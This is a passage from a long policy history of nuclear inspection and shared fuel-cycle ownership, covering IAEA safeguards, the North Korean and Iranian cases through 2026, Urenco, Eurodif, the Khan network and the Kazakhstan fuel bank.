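The IAEA already had the right to ask for a special inspection of an undeclared site, but it had never done so, and it needed some reason to choose one place over another. Its board responded in 1992 by asking states for design information as soon as they decided to build a plant; the old rule had let them wait until 180 days before nuclear material arrived. In 1997 the board approved the Additional Protocol, a second agreement that a state may sign on top of the first.

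A state with an Additional Protocol reports on its uranium mines, workshops that make centrifuge parts, exports of specialised equipment, nuclear research even where no uranium is present, and plans for the next ten years. Inspectors compare these reports with trade records, scientific papers and satellite pictures. The protocol also lets them visit many more places, usually on 24 hours' notice, and take samples there. But outside the places the state has listed, they normally need a question to resolve, and the state can suggest another way to answer it.

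Ozga treated such reforms as a partial return to ideas from the 1940s that governments had at first rejected on political grounds. The attempt to follow uranium from the mine onwards resembles the consultants' ideas, and the demand for wider access resembles those of Benedict's group. Participation is still voluntary, however. According to the Nuclear Weapons Ban Monitor's *The obligation to have Safeguards Agreements and Additional Protocols with the IAEA*, 47 states, including Brazil, which enriches uranium, had a full safeguards agreement but no Additional Protocol in force at the end of 2024.

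The known cases of secret nuclear work since 1990 give some idea of who finds it.

| State and activity | What brought it to light | What followed |
|---|---|---|
| Iraq: enrichment, found in 1991 | Inspections after a military defeat, with help from intelligence | Inspectors dismantled the programme |
| North Korea: undeclared plutonium, 1992 | IAEA samples, later satellite photographs | Refusal, withdrawal and a bomb |
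| Iran: enrichment plant at Natanz, 2002 | An exiled opposition group | Inspections, then sanctions |
| Libya: centrifuge purchases, 2003 | Western intelligence and the seizure of a cargo of parts | Libya gave up the programme |
| Syria: a reactor in the eastern desert, 2007 | Israeli and American intelligence | Israel bombed it |
| Iran: uranium traces at three sites, 2019–2020 | IAEA samples, after leads from intelligence | A finding of non-compliance in 2025 |

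The table cannot include undiscovered plants, and in most of the cases it lists, someone else told the inspectors where to look. The samples from North Korea and Iran show that inspectors can find a great deal once they are on a site. The Iranian visits and many of the later reforms depend on this skill.

Inspectors have also reached correct conclusions that governments rejected. They returned to Iraq in November 2002, after a four-year absence. In March 2003 Mohamed ElBaradei, the head of the IAEA, told the Security Council that inspectors had found no evidence of a revived nuclear weapons programme. US leaders believed that there was one, and the United States invaded two weeks later but found no such programme either. Barnard and colleagues had argued that vague warnings would leave governments unwilling to act. They gave less attention to the possibility that a government would act against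 the inspectors' advice.

### North Korea and the right to leave

North Korea joined the treaty in 1985 but did not bring its safeguards agreement into force until 1992. It then declared that it had separated plutonium only once, in 1990, and had obtained about 90 g. Inspectors took samples from the plant at Yongbyon and could test this claim by working out when the plutonium had been separated. One of its isotopes, plutonium-241, decays into americium-241 with a half-life of about 14 years. Chemical separation removes the americium, which then builds up again at a known rate, so a higher ratio of americium to plutonium-241 means the separation happened longer ago.

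The Yongbyon samples gave several dates, so North Korea had separated plutonium more than once. The waste also did not match the plutonium that North Korea had declared. The inspectors could not tell whether the undeclared plutonium amounted to grams or was enough for a bomb. To find out, Hans Blix, then head of the IAEA, asked in February 1993 to inspect two sites that American satellite photographs suggested were waste stores. North Korea refused, and in March it gave notice that it would leave the Non-Proliferation Treaty.

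This was better detective work than anyone in 1946 had expected of inspectors. After less than a year in North Korea, the inspectors had used a few wipes of dust to show that the government's declaration was false. The board reported North Korea to the Security Council, which in May 1993 called on the country to comply but imposed no penalty. China abstained and opposed sanctions. North Korea suspended its withdrawal in June, one day before it would have taken effect.

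In the spring of 1994 North Korean engineers unloaded the reactor's fuel without letting inspectors record where each rod had been, which destroyed the best remaining evidence of past operation. The United States considered bombing the nuclear site at Yongbyon, but Seoul was within range of North Korean artillery, and American commanders expected a war to cause enormous casualties. In October the two governments agreed instead that North Korea would freeze its reactor and reprocessing plant under IAEA monitoring, in return for fuel oil and two power reactors. The freeze lasted until 2002, when it broke down after the United States accused North Korea of a secret enrichment programme. North Korea expelled the inspectors that December and left the treaty in January 2003, claiming that only one day remained of the withdrawal notice it had given in 1993. It tested a bomb in October 2006. The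 Security Council imposed its first nuclear sanctions on the country five days later, thirteen years after the inspectors' discovery.

Baruch had wanted punishment to be automatic in this situation, with no veto. His clause probably would not have changed much. China's opposition was one obstacle, but South Korea and Japan, the countries most exposed to a war, did not want one either, and North Korean artillery would still have threatened Seoul whatever the vote. International ownership might have given an earlier and clearer warning, since North Korea would have had to seize the reactor and the reprocessing plant from foreign managers before it could start making plutonium for weapons. Other governments would still have had to decide whether to risk an attack on Seoul.

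*Governance of Dual-Use Technologies* cites North Korea as a case where internationally supported sanctions clearly failed to restrain a nuclear programme. The freeze on the programme worked better while it lasted, because inspectors could confirm every day that the seals were intact and the reactor was idle. North Korea agreed to the freeze in exchange for something it wanted.

### Iran under the 2015 agreement

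Iran was an original member of the treaty and began secretly buying centrifuge technology in the 1980s. After Natanz was exposed, the IAEA's board reported Iran to the Security Council in 2006. The Council ordered Iran to stop certain nuclear activities and, when it did not, imposed a series of sanctions, as the Arms Control Association's *IAEA Reports Iran to UN Security Council* (2026) recounts. Iran kept enriching uranium. In July 2015 it reached an agreement with China, France, Germany, Russia, Britain and the United States, under which it accepted limits on its programme and the others lifted sanctions.

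Under the agreement, Iran was for fifteen years to enrich uranium to no more than 3.67 per cent and keep no more than 300 kg of enriched uranium. This tested a capped national industry, an option Barnard and colleagues had not examined.

It also let inspectors follow nearly the whole chain of production. They monitored the concentrate from uranium mines and the workshops that made rotor tubes and bellows, the hardest parts of a centrifuge to manufacture. Instruments on the pipes at the enrichment plants measured the gas continuously. Iran applied the Additional Protocol as well. To run a secret enrichment plant, it would have needed uranium from a mine inspectors were not watching and centrifuges from a workshop they did not know about. The table draws on the IAEA's *Verification and monitoring in the Islamic Republic of Iran* (2025) and its later reports.

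| What inspectors could check | January 2016 to early 2021 | February 2021 to June 2025 | November 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Enrichment plants and uranium stocks | Yes | Yes, with fewer instruments | No |
| Production of centrifuges | Yes | No | No |
| Uranium concentrate | Yes | No | No |
| Undeclared sites, under the Additional Protocol | Yes | No | No |
| Bushehr power station | Yes | Yes | Yes |

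In September 2025 the IAEA estimated that this work would cost €10.4 million a year if Iran still allowed it. It listed 122 inspectors whom Iran had agreed to admit, though only some of them would have been in the country at any one time. The consultants of 1946 had wanted 300 inspectors for a single diffusion plant. Cameras, electronic seals and the small size of centrifuge plants explain part of the difference.

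From January 2016 until May 2019, inspectors repeatedly confirmed that Iran was keeping within the main limits. President Donald Trump nevertheless took the United States out of the agreement in May 2018 and restored American sanctions. Critics had objected that the limits would expire and that Iran would keep its centrifuges. Inspections could not settle these objections, which concerned the terms of the agreement rather than Iran's compliance. A year after the American withdrawal, Iran began to exceed the limits one at a time, and the IAEA reported each step within days. The agreement's numerical limits had provided the clear signals that the consultants thought only a monopoly could provide.

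In 2019 and 2020, inspectors using the Additional Protocol found man-made uranium particles at Varamin, Marivan and Turquzabad, three sites Iran had never declared, according to a 2025 IAEA statement. The traces came mostly from work done many years earlier, and Iran never gave an explanation that the agency found credible. The 2015 agreement therefore worked well for monitoring Iran's current nuclear activities but less well for resolving questions about its past work.

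On 23 February 2021 Iran stopped carrying out the 2015 nuclear agreement, including the Additional Protocol. It kept the cameras running for a time but withheld the recordings, and in June 2022 it had the cameras removed. The IAEA lost what it calls "continuity of knowledge", an unbroken record that connects one count to the next, and has said it cannot restore this record for centrifuges, heavy water and uranium concentrate. Inspectors could still count the centrifuges Iran shows them, but they could not work out from that how many it made in the meantime.

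Inspectors continued to check the uranium itself. In June 2025 the three known enrichment plants held more than 20,000 centrifuges, and inspectors were in two of them within three days of the first Israeli attack. They had directly verified 432.9 kg of the 440.9 kg of uranium enriched to 60 per cent and estimated the rest from operating records. Iran had built up this stock openly. Exceeding the limits broke the 2015 agreement, which the United States had already left, but the treaty itself sets no limit on enrichment. This is close to the breakout danger that Barnard and colleagues described. Other governments could tell from the inspectors' accurate accounts how close Iran was to being able to build a weapon, but the accounts gave them no way to reverse its progress.

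### What inspectors can account for since the attacks

On 12 June 2025 Iran told the IAEA that it was setting up a fourth enrichment plant, at Isfahan. The agency arranged to visit on 13 June, but Israel began bombing that morning and the inspectors never went. The same day Iran's foreign minister, Abbas Araghchi, wrote that his country would take "special measures" to protect its nuclear equipment and materials. The agency replied that Iran had to declare any transfer. It has received no declaration, so it cannot tell whether Iran's uranium is where the inspectors last saw it.

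Inspections partly recovered for a few months. The agency returned to Bushehr at the end of August and in September signed an agreement with Iran in Cairo on how to resume work elsewhere. Iran cancelled the agreement in November, on the day the IAEA's board passed a resolution demanding more information. By February 2026 inspectors had visited every undamaged plant at least once, except a power station in the early stages of construction, but they had not visited any of the bombed ones. On 28 February the United States and Israel attacked again, and the agency suspended its work for a second time.

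According to the IAEA's *Implementation of the NPT Safeguards Agreement* (4 June 2026), Iran had an estimated 9,874.9 kg of enriched uranium when the first attacks began. The agency can provide no information on the stock's current size, composition or whereabouts, and it does not know how many centrifuges Iran has. Of Iran's 22 declared nuclear facilities, it could vouch only for those at Bushehr.

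The two gaps are more serious together. A cascade of Iran's advanced IR-6 centrifuges contains about 174 machines that work as a unit. Common outside estimates of their performance suggest that one cascade, fed with about 50 kg of the 60 per cent uranium, could produce enough for a bomb in roughly a month. This would take less than 1 per cent of the centrifuges Iran had before the attacks and about a ninth of the uranium. A building for 174 machines need not be large. Iran denies that it wants a weapon, and nobody has shown that such a plant exists, but inspectors cannot rule it out.

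Satellites help inspectors a little, as they can show vehicles stopping at tunnels but not what is inside the vehicles or the tunnels. In February the IAEA reported regular vehicle traffic around the entrance to the tunnels at Isfahan where Iran had stored uranium enriched to 20 and 60 per cent. The agency's director general, Rafael Grossi, said in March that he believed much of the most highly enriched material was still there.

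The situation had hardly improved by the end of the year. In a confidential report of 13 November, the IAEA said it did not know exactly where the Isfahan enrichment plant was or whether it contained nuclear material, according to Reuters' *IAEA increasingly concerned about Iranian enrichment plant, its report says* (2026). Grossi told the board the following week that the only inspections of the past quarter had been at Bushehr. He has suggested that Iran begin with "incremental steps", according to the Hürriyet Daily News' *UN nuclear watchdog urges Iran to take 'steps' towards inspections*.

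Each side blames the other for the lost access. Iran's foreign ministry argues that the American and Israeli attacks caused what the board calls non-compliance (Xinhua, *Iran slams IAEA board resolution referring nuclear issue to UN Security Council*, 2026). Iran's ambassador to the agency called safe access to the bombed sites "materially impossible". The United States, Britain, France and Germany replied in November that no technical reason now prevented inspectors from going in (Murphy, *West presses Iran at IAEA to let inspections resume*, 2026).

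Iran has a real grievance, since the IAEA's member states have resolved that attacks on peaceful nuclear facilities violate international law. But bomb damage does not explain why Iran refused for months to let inspectors into undamaged plants in Tehran, or why it will not hand over a written account of its uranium. It had also stopped applying the Additional Protocol four years before the bombing began.

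The attacks destroyed or badly damaged Iran's three working enrichment plants, but they also ended the monitoring that had tracked its uranium to within a few kilograms. Whether the attacks were worth that loss depends largely on what Iran has done with the uranium since, which nobody outside Iran knows. Iran had declared the bombed plants, and this may make other governments more reluctant to declare theirs. Soviet officials had a similar worry in the 1940s, when they feared that inspectors' reports would guide an enemy's bombers.

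### Reporting a violation, and what happens next

The IAEA's statute requires its board to report non-compliance to the Security Council. The board found Iran non-compliant on 12 June 2025 but took fifteen months to report it. In the UK government's *NPT Safeguards Agreement with Iran* (2026), the four Western powers listed the meetings at which the board had given Iran more time by putting off the decision (June, September and November 2025, then March and June 2026). At the last of these, in a resolution published by the IAEA (2026), members noted that the agency could draw no conclusion for 2025 about Iran's previously declared material.

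The board finally voted to report Iran to the UN Security Council on 9 September 2026, by 23 votes to 3, with 8 abstentions. Russia, China and Niger voted against. The Arms Control Association thought the Council was unlikely to act, since Russia and China can veto its decisions and had joined Iran in condemning the resolution. Iran's president, Masoud Pezeshkian, said later that month that Iran would accept verification as part of a diplomatic agreement.

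The negotiators of the 2015 agreement with Iran tried to get round the veto in the UN Security Council with a procedure usually called snapback. Any remaining party to the agreement could complain that Iran was breaking it, and the Council would then have thirty days to vote to keep the old sanctions lifted. If it did not, they would return automatically. A veto, which normally protects the accused state, would therefore restore the sanctions. Britain, France and Germany used the procedure in August 2025, and the sanctions returned on 28 September.

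Iran declared the restored resolutions null and void, and Russia and China refused to recognise them. Inspectors have had less access since then. The procedure dealt with the legal side of the problem that divided Baruch and Gromyko, but sanctions still depend on states applying them.

In North Korea and Iran, inspectors gave warning years before anyone could have been sure of a bomb, but governments disagreed about what the warning justified. That disagreement supports the pessimists of 1946 more than any failure of measurement does. Ozga found that some states acted on their own where the system gave too little assurance, as Israel did in Iraq in 1981, in Syria in 2007 and in Iran. An international owner would have faced this problem too, although proposals for a shared enrichment plant with Iran are partly meant to give earlier warning.

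### The members that did not seek weapons

Nine states have nuclear weapons. The Non-Proliferation Treaty recognises five of them as nuclear-weapon states, and India, Israel and Pakistan never joined it. North Korea is the only state that joined as a non-nuclear member and then built a bomb. In 1963 President Kennedy feared that fifteen to twenty-five countries might have nuclear weapons in the 1970s. In his preface to *Governance of Dual-Use Technologies*, Rosner called it remarkable that major violations of the treaty had remained so few.

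It is hard to know how much of states' restraint to credit to inspectors. Most members have never had anything worth diverting. About a hundred hold a "small quantities protocol", which suspends most of the usual inspection rules because they have little or no nuclear material. Inspectors hardly ever visit these states, so their restraint provides very little evidence about whether inspection works. The IAEA board decided in 2005 that the original version of this exemption was a weakness, but 15 states still had it after the changes of 2024.

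The states that could have built a bomb had reasons besides inspection not to. West Germany, Japan and South Korea relied on American protection, and the United States pressed South Korea and Taiwan to abandon weapons work in the 1970s and 1980s. Sweden had largely given up its own weapons research by the time it signed the Non-Proliferation Treaty. Governments that had already decided against the bomb were also the most willing to accept inspection, so simply comparing the treaty's members with non-members would overstate the effect of inspections.

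Even so, inspection may have made those decisions easier to keep. Japan has a large stock of plutonium, and its neighbours would have more reason to fear it if no outsider had counted it. The case is clearer for South Africa, which built six bombs outside the treaty, dismantled them, joined in 1991 and opened its records. Inspectors spent about two years comparing the enrichment plant's production with the uranium that remained, and found nothing to suggest that South Africa had kept any back. Its government wanted other states to believe that the bombs were gone, and its own word would not have been enough.

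Iraq, Libya and Syria put most of their weapons effort into secret sites, and Iran did the same with its early enrichment work, although using a declared plant would often have been quicker and cheaper. They presumably expected inspectors to notice if they misused a declared plant. If so, safeguards at those plants delayed these governments by years and gave intelligence agencies more time to find the secret sites. This evidence is biased, because a small diversion that succeeded would not appear in the record. Iraq's 1990 plan also shows that a government in enough of a hurry may risk detection.

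## Shared ownership of enrichment plants and fuel banks

Several arrangements lie between a worldwide monopoly and a national plant that admits inspectors. A few states can own an enrichment plant together, or an international body can hold a stock of fuel for countries whose suppliers fail to deliver. President Eisenhower proposed such a stock to the UN General Assembly on 8 December 1953, in a speech usually known as "Atoms for Peace". Under his plan, governments with atomic programmes would give part of their uranium and fissile material to a new international agency, which would guard it and distribute it for use in power stations, medicine and farming.

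Eisenhower recommended the plan partly because it could start before anyone had settled the argument over worldwide inspection. It placed no controls on American or Soviet bombs and plants. He noted in his diary that the United States could give two or three times as much material as the Soviet Union and still improve its relative position. The Soviet government objected in 1954 that reactors supplied by the agency would make plutonium, so the plan could increase the world's stock of bomb material. The objection was correct, and it meant the agency would need inspectors, at least at the reactors it supplied.

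### Powers the IAEA hardly used

The Statute that governments approved in October 1956 gave the IAEA several powers of an owner. The agency may accept fissile material from its members, store it, supply it to others, and build its own plants where existing ones are inadequate. It must spread its stores so that no country or region holds a large concentration, a rule that closely resembles the strategic balance in the 1946 plan. In projects under its safeguards, it can also require a state to deposit any plutonium the state does not currently need.

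The United States offered the agency 5,000 kg of uranium-235, the Soviet Union 50 kg and Britain 20 kg. The first customer was Japan, which asked in 1958 for three tonnes of natural uranium for a research reactor, and Canada provided it. Few other countries followed, because a government could usually get its reactor and fuel faster by asking Washington directly. The United States signed dozens of bilateral agreements in the 1950s, which brought it customers and influence. Ozga treated these agreements as undermining international control.

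The agency had no more success with its power over plutonium. In 1978 its director general invited governments to work out how to use that power. According to the IAEA's *Multilateral Approaches to the Nuclear Fuel Cycle* (2005), a report by an independent group of experts, the delegates considered three sets of rules for releasing plutonium from storage and had agreed on none when they finished in November 1982. Any rule would have had a drawback. If a state can have its plutonium back on request, storage gives other governments little more than some warning, but if the agency can refuse, a state that has paid for reprocessing may be unable to fuel its reactors.

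### Euratom's legal title

In March 1957, six western European states signed a treaty in Rome that created the European Atomic Energy Community, or Euratom, and made it the owner of all the fissile material that its members produce or import for civilian use. A German power company therefore does not own the enriched uranium it buys, but the treaty gives it an unlimited right to use and consume the uranium as long as it accepts inspection and meets a few other duties. The company decides when to load the fuel and how to run the reactor, so Euratom's ownership involves almost none of the management that the planners of 1946 had in mind.

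The title also stops short of military material. France, a founding member, tested its first atomic bomb in February 1960 without breaking the treaty.

Euratom has its own inspectors and, unlike the IAEA, can place a company that breaks the rules under outside administration for up to four months. The European Commission did this in 1990 to a fuel factory at Lingen in West Germany, which had shipped enriched uranium to the United States by mistake. This is international management, if only for a few months, but the power comes from the treaty's chapter on inspection and does not depend on the Community owning uranium.

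### Urenco and Eurodif

Britain, West Germany and the Netherlands signed the Treaty of Almelo in 1970 to develop gas centrifuges together, and their company, Urenco, built enrichment plants in all three countries. France led a rival group, Eurodif, which built a single gaseous diffusion plant in the Rhône valley. Both were mainly commercial ventures. The IAEA group found that neither had non-proliferation as its explicit purpose, although both contributed to it.

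The governments also had politics in mind. Enriching uranium on German soil was politically sensitive around 1970, so the first German-owned capacity went to the Netherlands, where a Dutch and German team ran it. Urenco's managers make the business decisions, and a Joint Committee of the three governments decides on safeguards, secrecy, acceptable customers and the location of major plants.

| | Owner | Operator | Who holds the technology | Who inspects |
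|---|---|---|---|---|
| Euratom, civilian fissile material | The Community, in law | National companies and governments | Each company or state | Euratom and the IAEA |
| Urenco | British and Dutch governments, German power companies | Urenco | The three partner countries | The IAEA, with Euratom or, since Britain left Euratom, the British regulator |
| Eurodif's diffusion plant, closed in 2012 | France, with Italian, Spanish, Belgian and Iranian shares | France | France | Euratom |
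| IAEA fuel bank, Kazakhstan | The IAEA | A Kazakh company stores the fuel | No enrichment on site | The IAEA |

For much of its first twenty years, Urenco was less international than its treaty suggests. The partners had already spent heavily on their own centrifuges, and in 1974 they agreed that each could continue with its own design. They had meant to share the cost of every plant equally, but by the mid-1970s the host country was paying two-thirds, and later 90 per cent. A single management began running the whole group only after a reorganisation in 1993, with plant design in Britain, centrifuge manufacture in the Netherlands and research in Germany.

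This division of labour offers some protection against breakout. If the Dutch government seized the plant at Almelo, it could probably keep the centrifuges running, but it would have to rebuild a research programme before it could develop better ones. It would not need better centrifuges to make a bomb, however, so the arrangement protects less against a rapid attempt to build one than against a long arms race.

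France kept control of Eurodif's enrichment technology. The other partners contributed money and received enriched uranium in proportion, but they had no access to the porous barriers on which the process depends. The IAEA group thought this was the better model where most partners do not already know how to enrich uranium, and credited it with restricting every kind of proliferation risk. That assessment is generous, because France already had nuclear weapons and Eurodif did not have to prevent it from building them. Restricting proliferation would be much harder with the same arrangement in a country without nuclear weapons.

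Iran joined Eurodif in 1975, taking over a share of about 10 per cent that Sweden had given up, and lent a billion dollars towards the plant. After the revolution of 1979, the new government cancelled the power stations that would have used the uranium and stopped its payments. When it later asked for uranium, France refused. The two governments settled the loan dispute in 1991. Iran recovered most of its money and kept its shares, but never received any enriched uranium from the plant.

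The expert group compared Iran with Italy, which had also agreed to buy more uranium than it could use, and concluded that a shared plant needs a sound commercial basis. Iranian officials have cited Eurodif ever since as proof that a share in a foreign plant is worthless in a political dispute. Iran's own cancellation weakens that argument, but a government deciding whether to rely on a plant abroad would still notice that a shareholder had asked for uranium and not received it.

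### The designs that Khan took

Abdul Qadeer Khan, a Pakistani metallurgist, joined an engineering laboratory in Amsterdam in 1972 that was a contractor to Urenco's Dutch partner. In late 1974, a few months after India's first nuclear test, Khan spent about two weeks at the Almelo plant, helping translate German centrifuge designs into Dutch. He had already offered his services to Pakistan's prime minister. A colleague, Frits Veerman, warned his superiors that Khan was behaving like a spy. Khan left for Pakistan in December 1975 with designs and knowledge of the firms that made the parts.

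Pakistan built its enrichment plant at Kahuta with knowledge of Urenco's centrifuges and tested nuclear weapons in 1998. A. Q. Khan's network sold centrifuge technology to Iran, Libya and North Korea, and Iran's first working centrifuge, the IR-1, derives from a Dutch design. No Urenco partner is known to have diverted uranium, but the centrifuges that most worry other governments were based partly on Urenco's drawings.

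Germany was sharing its designs with the Netherlands, which is why they needed translating. This cooperation put the drawings in a second country, within reach of more people, some of whom worked for firms that the Joint Committee did not supervise closely. A purely national programme could have lost its secrets too, since the Dutch laboratory was lax about security and Khan was an employee of a local contractor, not a representative of a partner state.

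The planners of 1946 wanted to share all atomic knowledge eventually, assuming that an international owner would control the uranium. Urenco shared knowledge when no one had that control. A spy who stole drawings from the Authority proposed in 1946 would still have needed a secret source of ore, whereas Pakistan could mine its own.

Eurochemic, a reprocessing company that thirteen European states set up in 1959, was meant to spread knowledge. Its plant at Mol in Belgium trained engineers from the member countries, several of which went on to build their own industries. The IAEA group counted this as a success for Eurochemic but a poor model for limiting the number of reprocessing plants.

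### Machines the host cannot open

The usual response to the Khan case is to let partners share a plant without sharing its technology. The supplier's engineers install and maintain sealed centrifuges and remove broken ones, while local staff handle the uranium going in and coming out. The industry calls this a "black box". Urenco's plant in New Mexico, which opened in 2010, and the centrifuge plant that replaced Eurodif's in France both work this way. Both host countries already had nuclear weapons and were mainly interested in cheap enrichment.

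Sealed machines would probably have stopped Khan, who needed drawings and materials data. They would be less effective against a host government. A state that expelled the foreign engineers could cut open a centrifuge and try to copy it, although that takes years. It could also try to run the machines without opening them. The supplier might build in a way to disable them, but the host would then have to accept that a foreign company could switch off part of its fuel supply.

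### The expert group of 2005

The discovery of Khan's network and of Iran's secret plant revived interest in shared ownership. In 2003 the IAEA's head, ElBaradei, proposed limiting enrichment and reprocessing to plants under multilateral control, and in June 2004 he appointed the expert group, led by Bruno Pellaud, a former head of the agency's safeguards department. Glaser (2009), in *Internationalization of the Nuclear Fuel Cycle*, attributed the debate of those years largely to the fear that more and more countries would acquire such plants.

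*Which Way Forward For Multilateral Approaches?* (Pellaud, 2005) listed four studies of the same question from the 1970s and 1980s. Most of the schemes were technically feasible, and some looked profitable. One study, which ended in 1977, estimated that a regional reprocessing centre would need 40 to 60 per cent less investment than separate national plants in countries with fairly large nuclear programmes. The profit estimate assumed a uranium price of $40 a pound. Three years later the price had fallen below $30, too low for reprocessing to be profitable, and nobody built a regional centre. Governments had also failed to agree on what a state must promise before it could take part.

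Pellaud's group compared each option with a national plant under existing safeguards and applied two main tests. For "assurance of non-proliferation", it asked how far an arrangement would reduce the risks of diversion, theft, leaked technology, a secret parallel plant, and breakout by the host. For "assurance of supply", it asked whether a customer could count on getting fuel at a competitive price even during a political dispute. The two goals can conflict. A supplier that keeps the right to stop deliveries has some leverage over a customer that starts to misbehave, but this also gives the customer a reason to want its own plant.

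| Option | Main advantages | Main difficulties |
|---|---|---|
| Suppliers promise to replace a cancelled delivery | Easy to arrange, and no technology spreads | Somebody must pay for idle capacity, and the suppliers' governments can still refuse |
| A group of governments, or the IAEA, guarantees supply | A broader promise than one company's | The IAEA's board of 35 governments must approve its guarantees |
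| States convert a national plant to shared ownership | No new plant, and possibly new safeguards at an old one | Existing property rights, and most of the plants are in nuclear-armed states |
| States build a new shared plant | Staff of several nationalities watch one another | Wider access to know-how, in a market that already has enough capacity |

The market already provided most customers with a reliable supply. Over two years, one Finnish power station had bought uranium from mines in seven countries and enrichment from three companies. A shared plant would have had to compete with those suppliers, and the group pointed out that such a plant made economic sense only if it served many reactors or could win customers on the world market.

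The group liked the idea of fewer, larger plants because inspectors could watch each one more closely, but it did not work out the risk that comes with size. Enrichers measure effort in separative work units, and making enough bomb-grade uranium for one weapon from natural uranium takes roughly 5,400 of them. Japan's commercial plant, a fairly small one, could do 1.05 million a year in 2005, or 5,400 in about two days. A host country that seized such a plant would first have to rearrange the piping, which would take far longer than two days. It could then produce material for dozens of bombs in the time a small national plant would need for one.

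The group made five recommendations, ordered from easy to ambitious. It said governments should back long-term supply contracts, then add guarantees involving the IAEA, then encourage owners to convert existing plants voluntarily and build new ones jointly. If nuclear power expanded greatly, governments might organise the whole fuel cycle by region. The members stated in the report that they did not all agree these steps were desirable or even feasible.

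### The right to enrich

The Non-Proliferation Treaty refers to an "inalienable right" to peaceful nuclear energy. In February 2004 President George W. Bush proposed denying enrichment and reprocessing technology to states that did not already have working plants. Many governments thought this broke the treaty's bargain, especially as they saw little progress towards the disarmament that the nuclear-weapon states had promised.

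Few of these governments were planning to enrich, and a country with two reactors would lose money on its own plant. But a permanent promise not to enrich would bind a later government with twenty reactors, or with a supplier that had become hostile. It would also put into law a division between states that may enrich and states that may not. The IAEA group concluded that a binding rule would change the treaty's bargain. Non-nuclear states would probably accept one only if it applied to every state and came with further disarmament. The group considered voluntary arrangements more promising, since the treaty did not prevent a state from making a contract.

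Some states have accepted this kind of limit. In 2009 the United Arab Emirates promised not to enrich uranium or reprocess fuel, as part of a nuclear cooperation agreement with the United States, and went on to build four large power reactors that run on imported fuel. Governments that want electricity and trust their suppliers can do without their own enrichment plant. It is harder to design an arrangement for a government that distrusts the suppliers or wants the option of building a bomb, and outsiders often cannot tell which of these motives matters more.

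### The fuel bank in Kazakhstan

A fuel bank is meant for governments that do not trust their suppliers. In 2006 the Nuclear Threat Initiative, an American foundation, offered the IAEA $50 million from the investor Warren Buffett to set one up, on condition that governments gave another $100 million. The United States, the European Union, the United Arab Emirates, Kuwait, Norway and Kazakhstan provided that money. The IAEA's board approved the bank in December 2010, and the uranium arrived in late 2019 at a metallurgical plant in Ust-Kamenogorsk, in eastern Kazakhstan.

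The International Atomic Energy Agency owns about 90 tonnes of low enriched uranium at its fuel bank in Kazakhstan, roughly one full load for a large power reactor. A state can buy from the bank if a supplier has cut it off for political reasons and it cannot find fuel on the market. The state must also have a full safeguards agreement and a clean inspection record.

A country that draws on the IAEA fuel bank does not have to give up enrichment. The 2005 expert group had expected a fuel guarantee to require such a promise, but many IAEA members would have opposed a bank that required it. Leaving the promise out made the bank acceptable but also removed most of its direct effect on the spread of enrichment plants. Governments can still argue, at home or abroad, that a country with access to the bank has less need for its own plant. No state asked to draw on the bank in its first five years.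 This may mean that the market works well, as the group had found, or that the states with the worst relations with suppliers do not expect to qualify.

The IAEA's fuel bank is the clearest use so far of the powers that Eisenhower's 1953 speech inspired. The agency owns nuclear fuel and can supply it on terms set in advance. Eisenhower's proposal took sixty-six years to carry out, partly because hardly anybody needed the fuel.

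### A consortium with Iran

In May 2025 the United States wanted Iran to stop enriching uranium, and Iran refused. On 11 May Iran's foreign minister, Abbas Araghchi, suggested a regional consortium with Saudi Arabia and the United Arab Emirates, possibly with American involvement, according to RFE/RL's *Iran Pitches Enrichment Consortium To Save Nuclear Program*. The American envoy, Steve Witkoff, proposed his own version on 31 May. Fassihi, Sanger and Swan (2025), in *US proposes interim step in Iran nuclear talks allowing some enrichment*, reported that his proposal would let Iran keep enriching at low levels while the parties negotiated over new plants under regional management. Iran would have to stop enriching on its own soil once it began to receive the benefits.

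Both sides were now proposing a consortium but disagreed about where to put it. An Iranian official told Axios that Iran could accept one on its own territory (*Iran could accept nuclear consortium on its soil, Iranian official says*, 2025). According to Sinaiee's *Island vibes?* (2025), the supreme leader, Ali Khamenei, said on 4 June that halting enrichment inside Iran was "out of the question". Israel began bombing Iran nine days later, just before the next round of talks. Responsible Statecraft, an American magazine critical of the attacks, claimed that President Trump had been considering a consortium that would allow limited enrichment in Iran for a fixed period.

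The location of a jointly owned plant matters more than who holds the shares. A plant in another Gulf country would make Iran a customer and part-owner, as it was in Eurodif, and Iran would have to trust its partners to deliver in a crisis. A plant in Iran that used Iranian centrifuges would give Iran the role France had in Eurodif. Iran would have the technology, the building and probably most of the staff. Foreign managers could raise the alarm if Iran seized the plant, but they could not stop the seizure.

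A legal plant in Iran could also provide cover for a secret one. The IAEA group saw this risk in any shared plant in a country new to enrichment. Sealed foreign machines would not help much, because Iran already knows how to build its own and inspectors do not know how many it has. The partners might also learn from Iran how to enrich uranium, which would repeat Urenco's problem in a region with more rivalry. A consortium could still be worth having if it capped the plant's size, kept stocks low and had outsiders in the plant every day. The Washington Institute's *An “Enrichment Consortium” Is No Panacea for the Iran Nuclear Dilemma* called such schemes face-saving steps. That description is fair, but an agreement may need such a step if both governments are to claim success.

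According to *U.S. Negotiators Were Ill-Prepared for Serious Nuclear Talks With Iran* (Davenport, 2026), talks resumed in early 2026, and at Geneva on 26 February Iran offered to pause enrichment for several years and then resume it for research reactors. It would enrich to as much as 20 per cent, with up to 30 cascades of IR-6 centrifuges (about 5,200 machines), and would not build up a stock of enriched gas. Witkoff offered free fuel for the research reactors instead. The Iranians refused, reportedly calling the offer an assault on their dignity.

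The refusal is weak evidence that Iran only wanted to enrich, although Witkoff took it as a sign of this. Fuel from the United States would have required a cooperation agreement that Congress could block, and Trump had already left one agreement while Iran was complying with it. A promise from one hostile government is about the worst case on which to test supply assurance. But Iran's own offer was not very reassuring either. Davenport, who sharply criticised the American negotiators, thought it too loose to be an effective barrier to a weapon. The United States and Israel attacked Iran two days later.

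Proposals for a shared enrichment plant have continued after both rounds of bombing. Kobayashi (2026), in *The Iranian Nuclear Development Issue and The Concept of a Middle East*, returned to the idea after the first, and the Arms Control Association's *Trump’s Chaotic and Reckless Iran Nuclear Policy* urged the United States to accept limited Iranian enrichment within a consortium of Gulf states. Diplomats have focused more on the uranium Iran already has. In late October 2026 the Indian news agency ANI (2026) reported a draft framework under which Iran might send its highly enriched uranium to a third country. Iran's security chief has ruled that out, according to RFE/RL's *Iranian Security Chief Insists Enriched Uranium Won't Leave Country*. Iran then sent a new nuclear proposal through Qatar but said it would discuss the proposal only after the United States had met seven demands, according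 to Reuters' *Iran sent nuclear proposal to the US via Qatar, senior Iranian official* (2026). The official did not disclose the proposal's terms, and no government has announced agreement on a shared plant.

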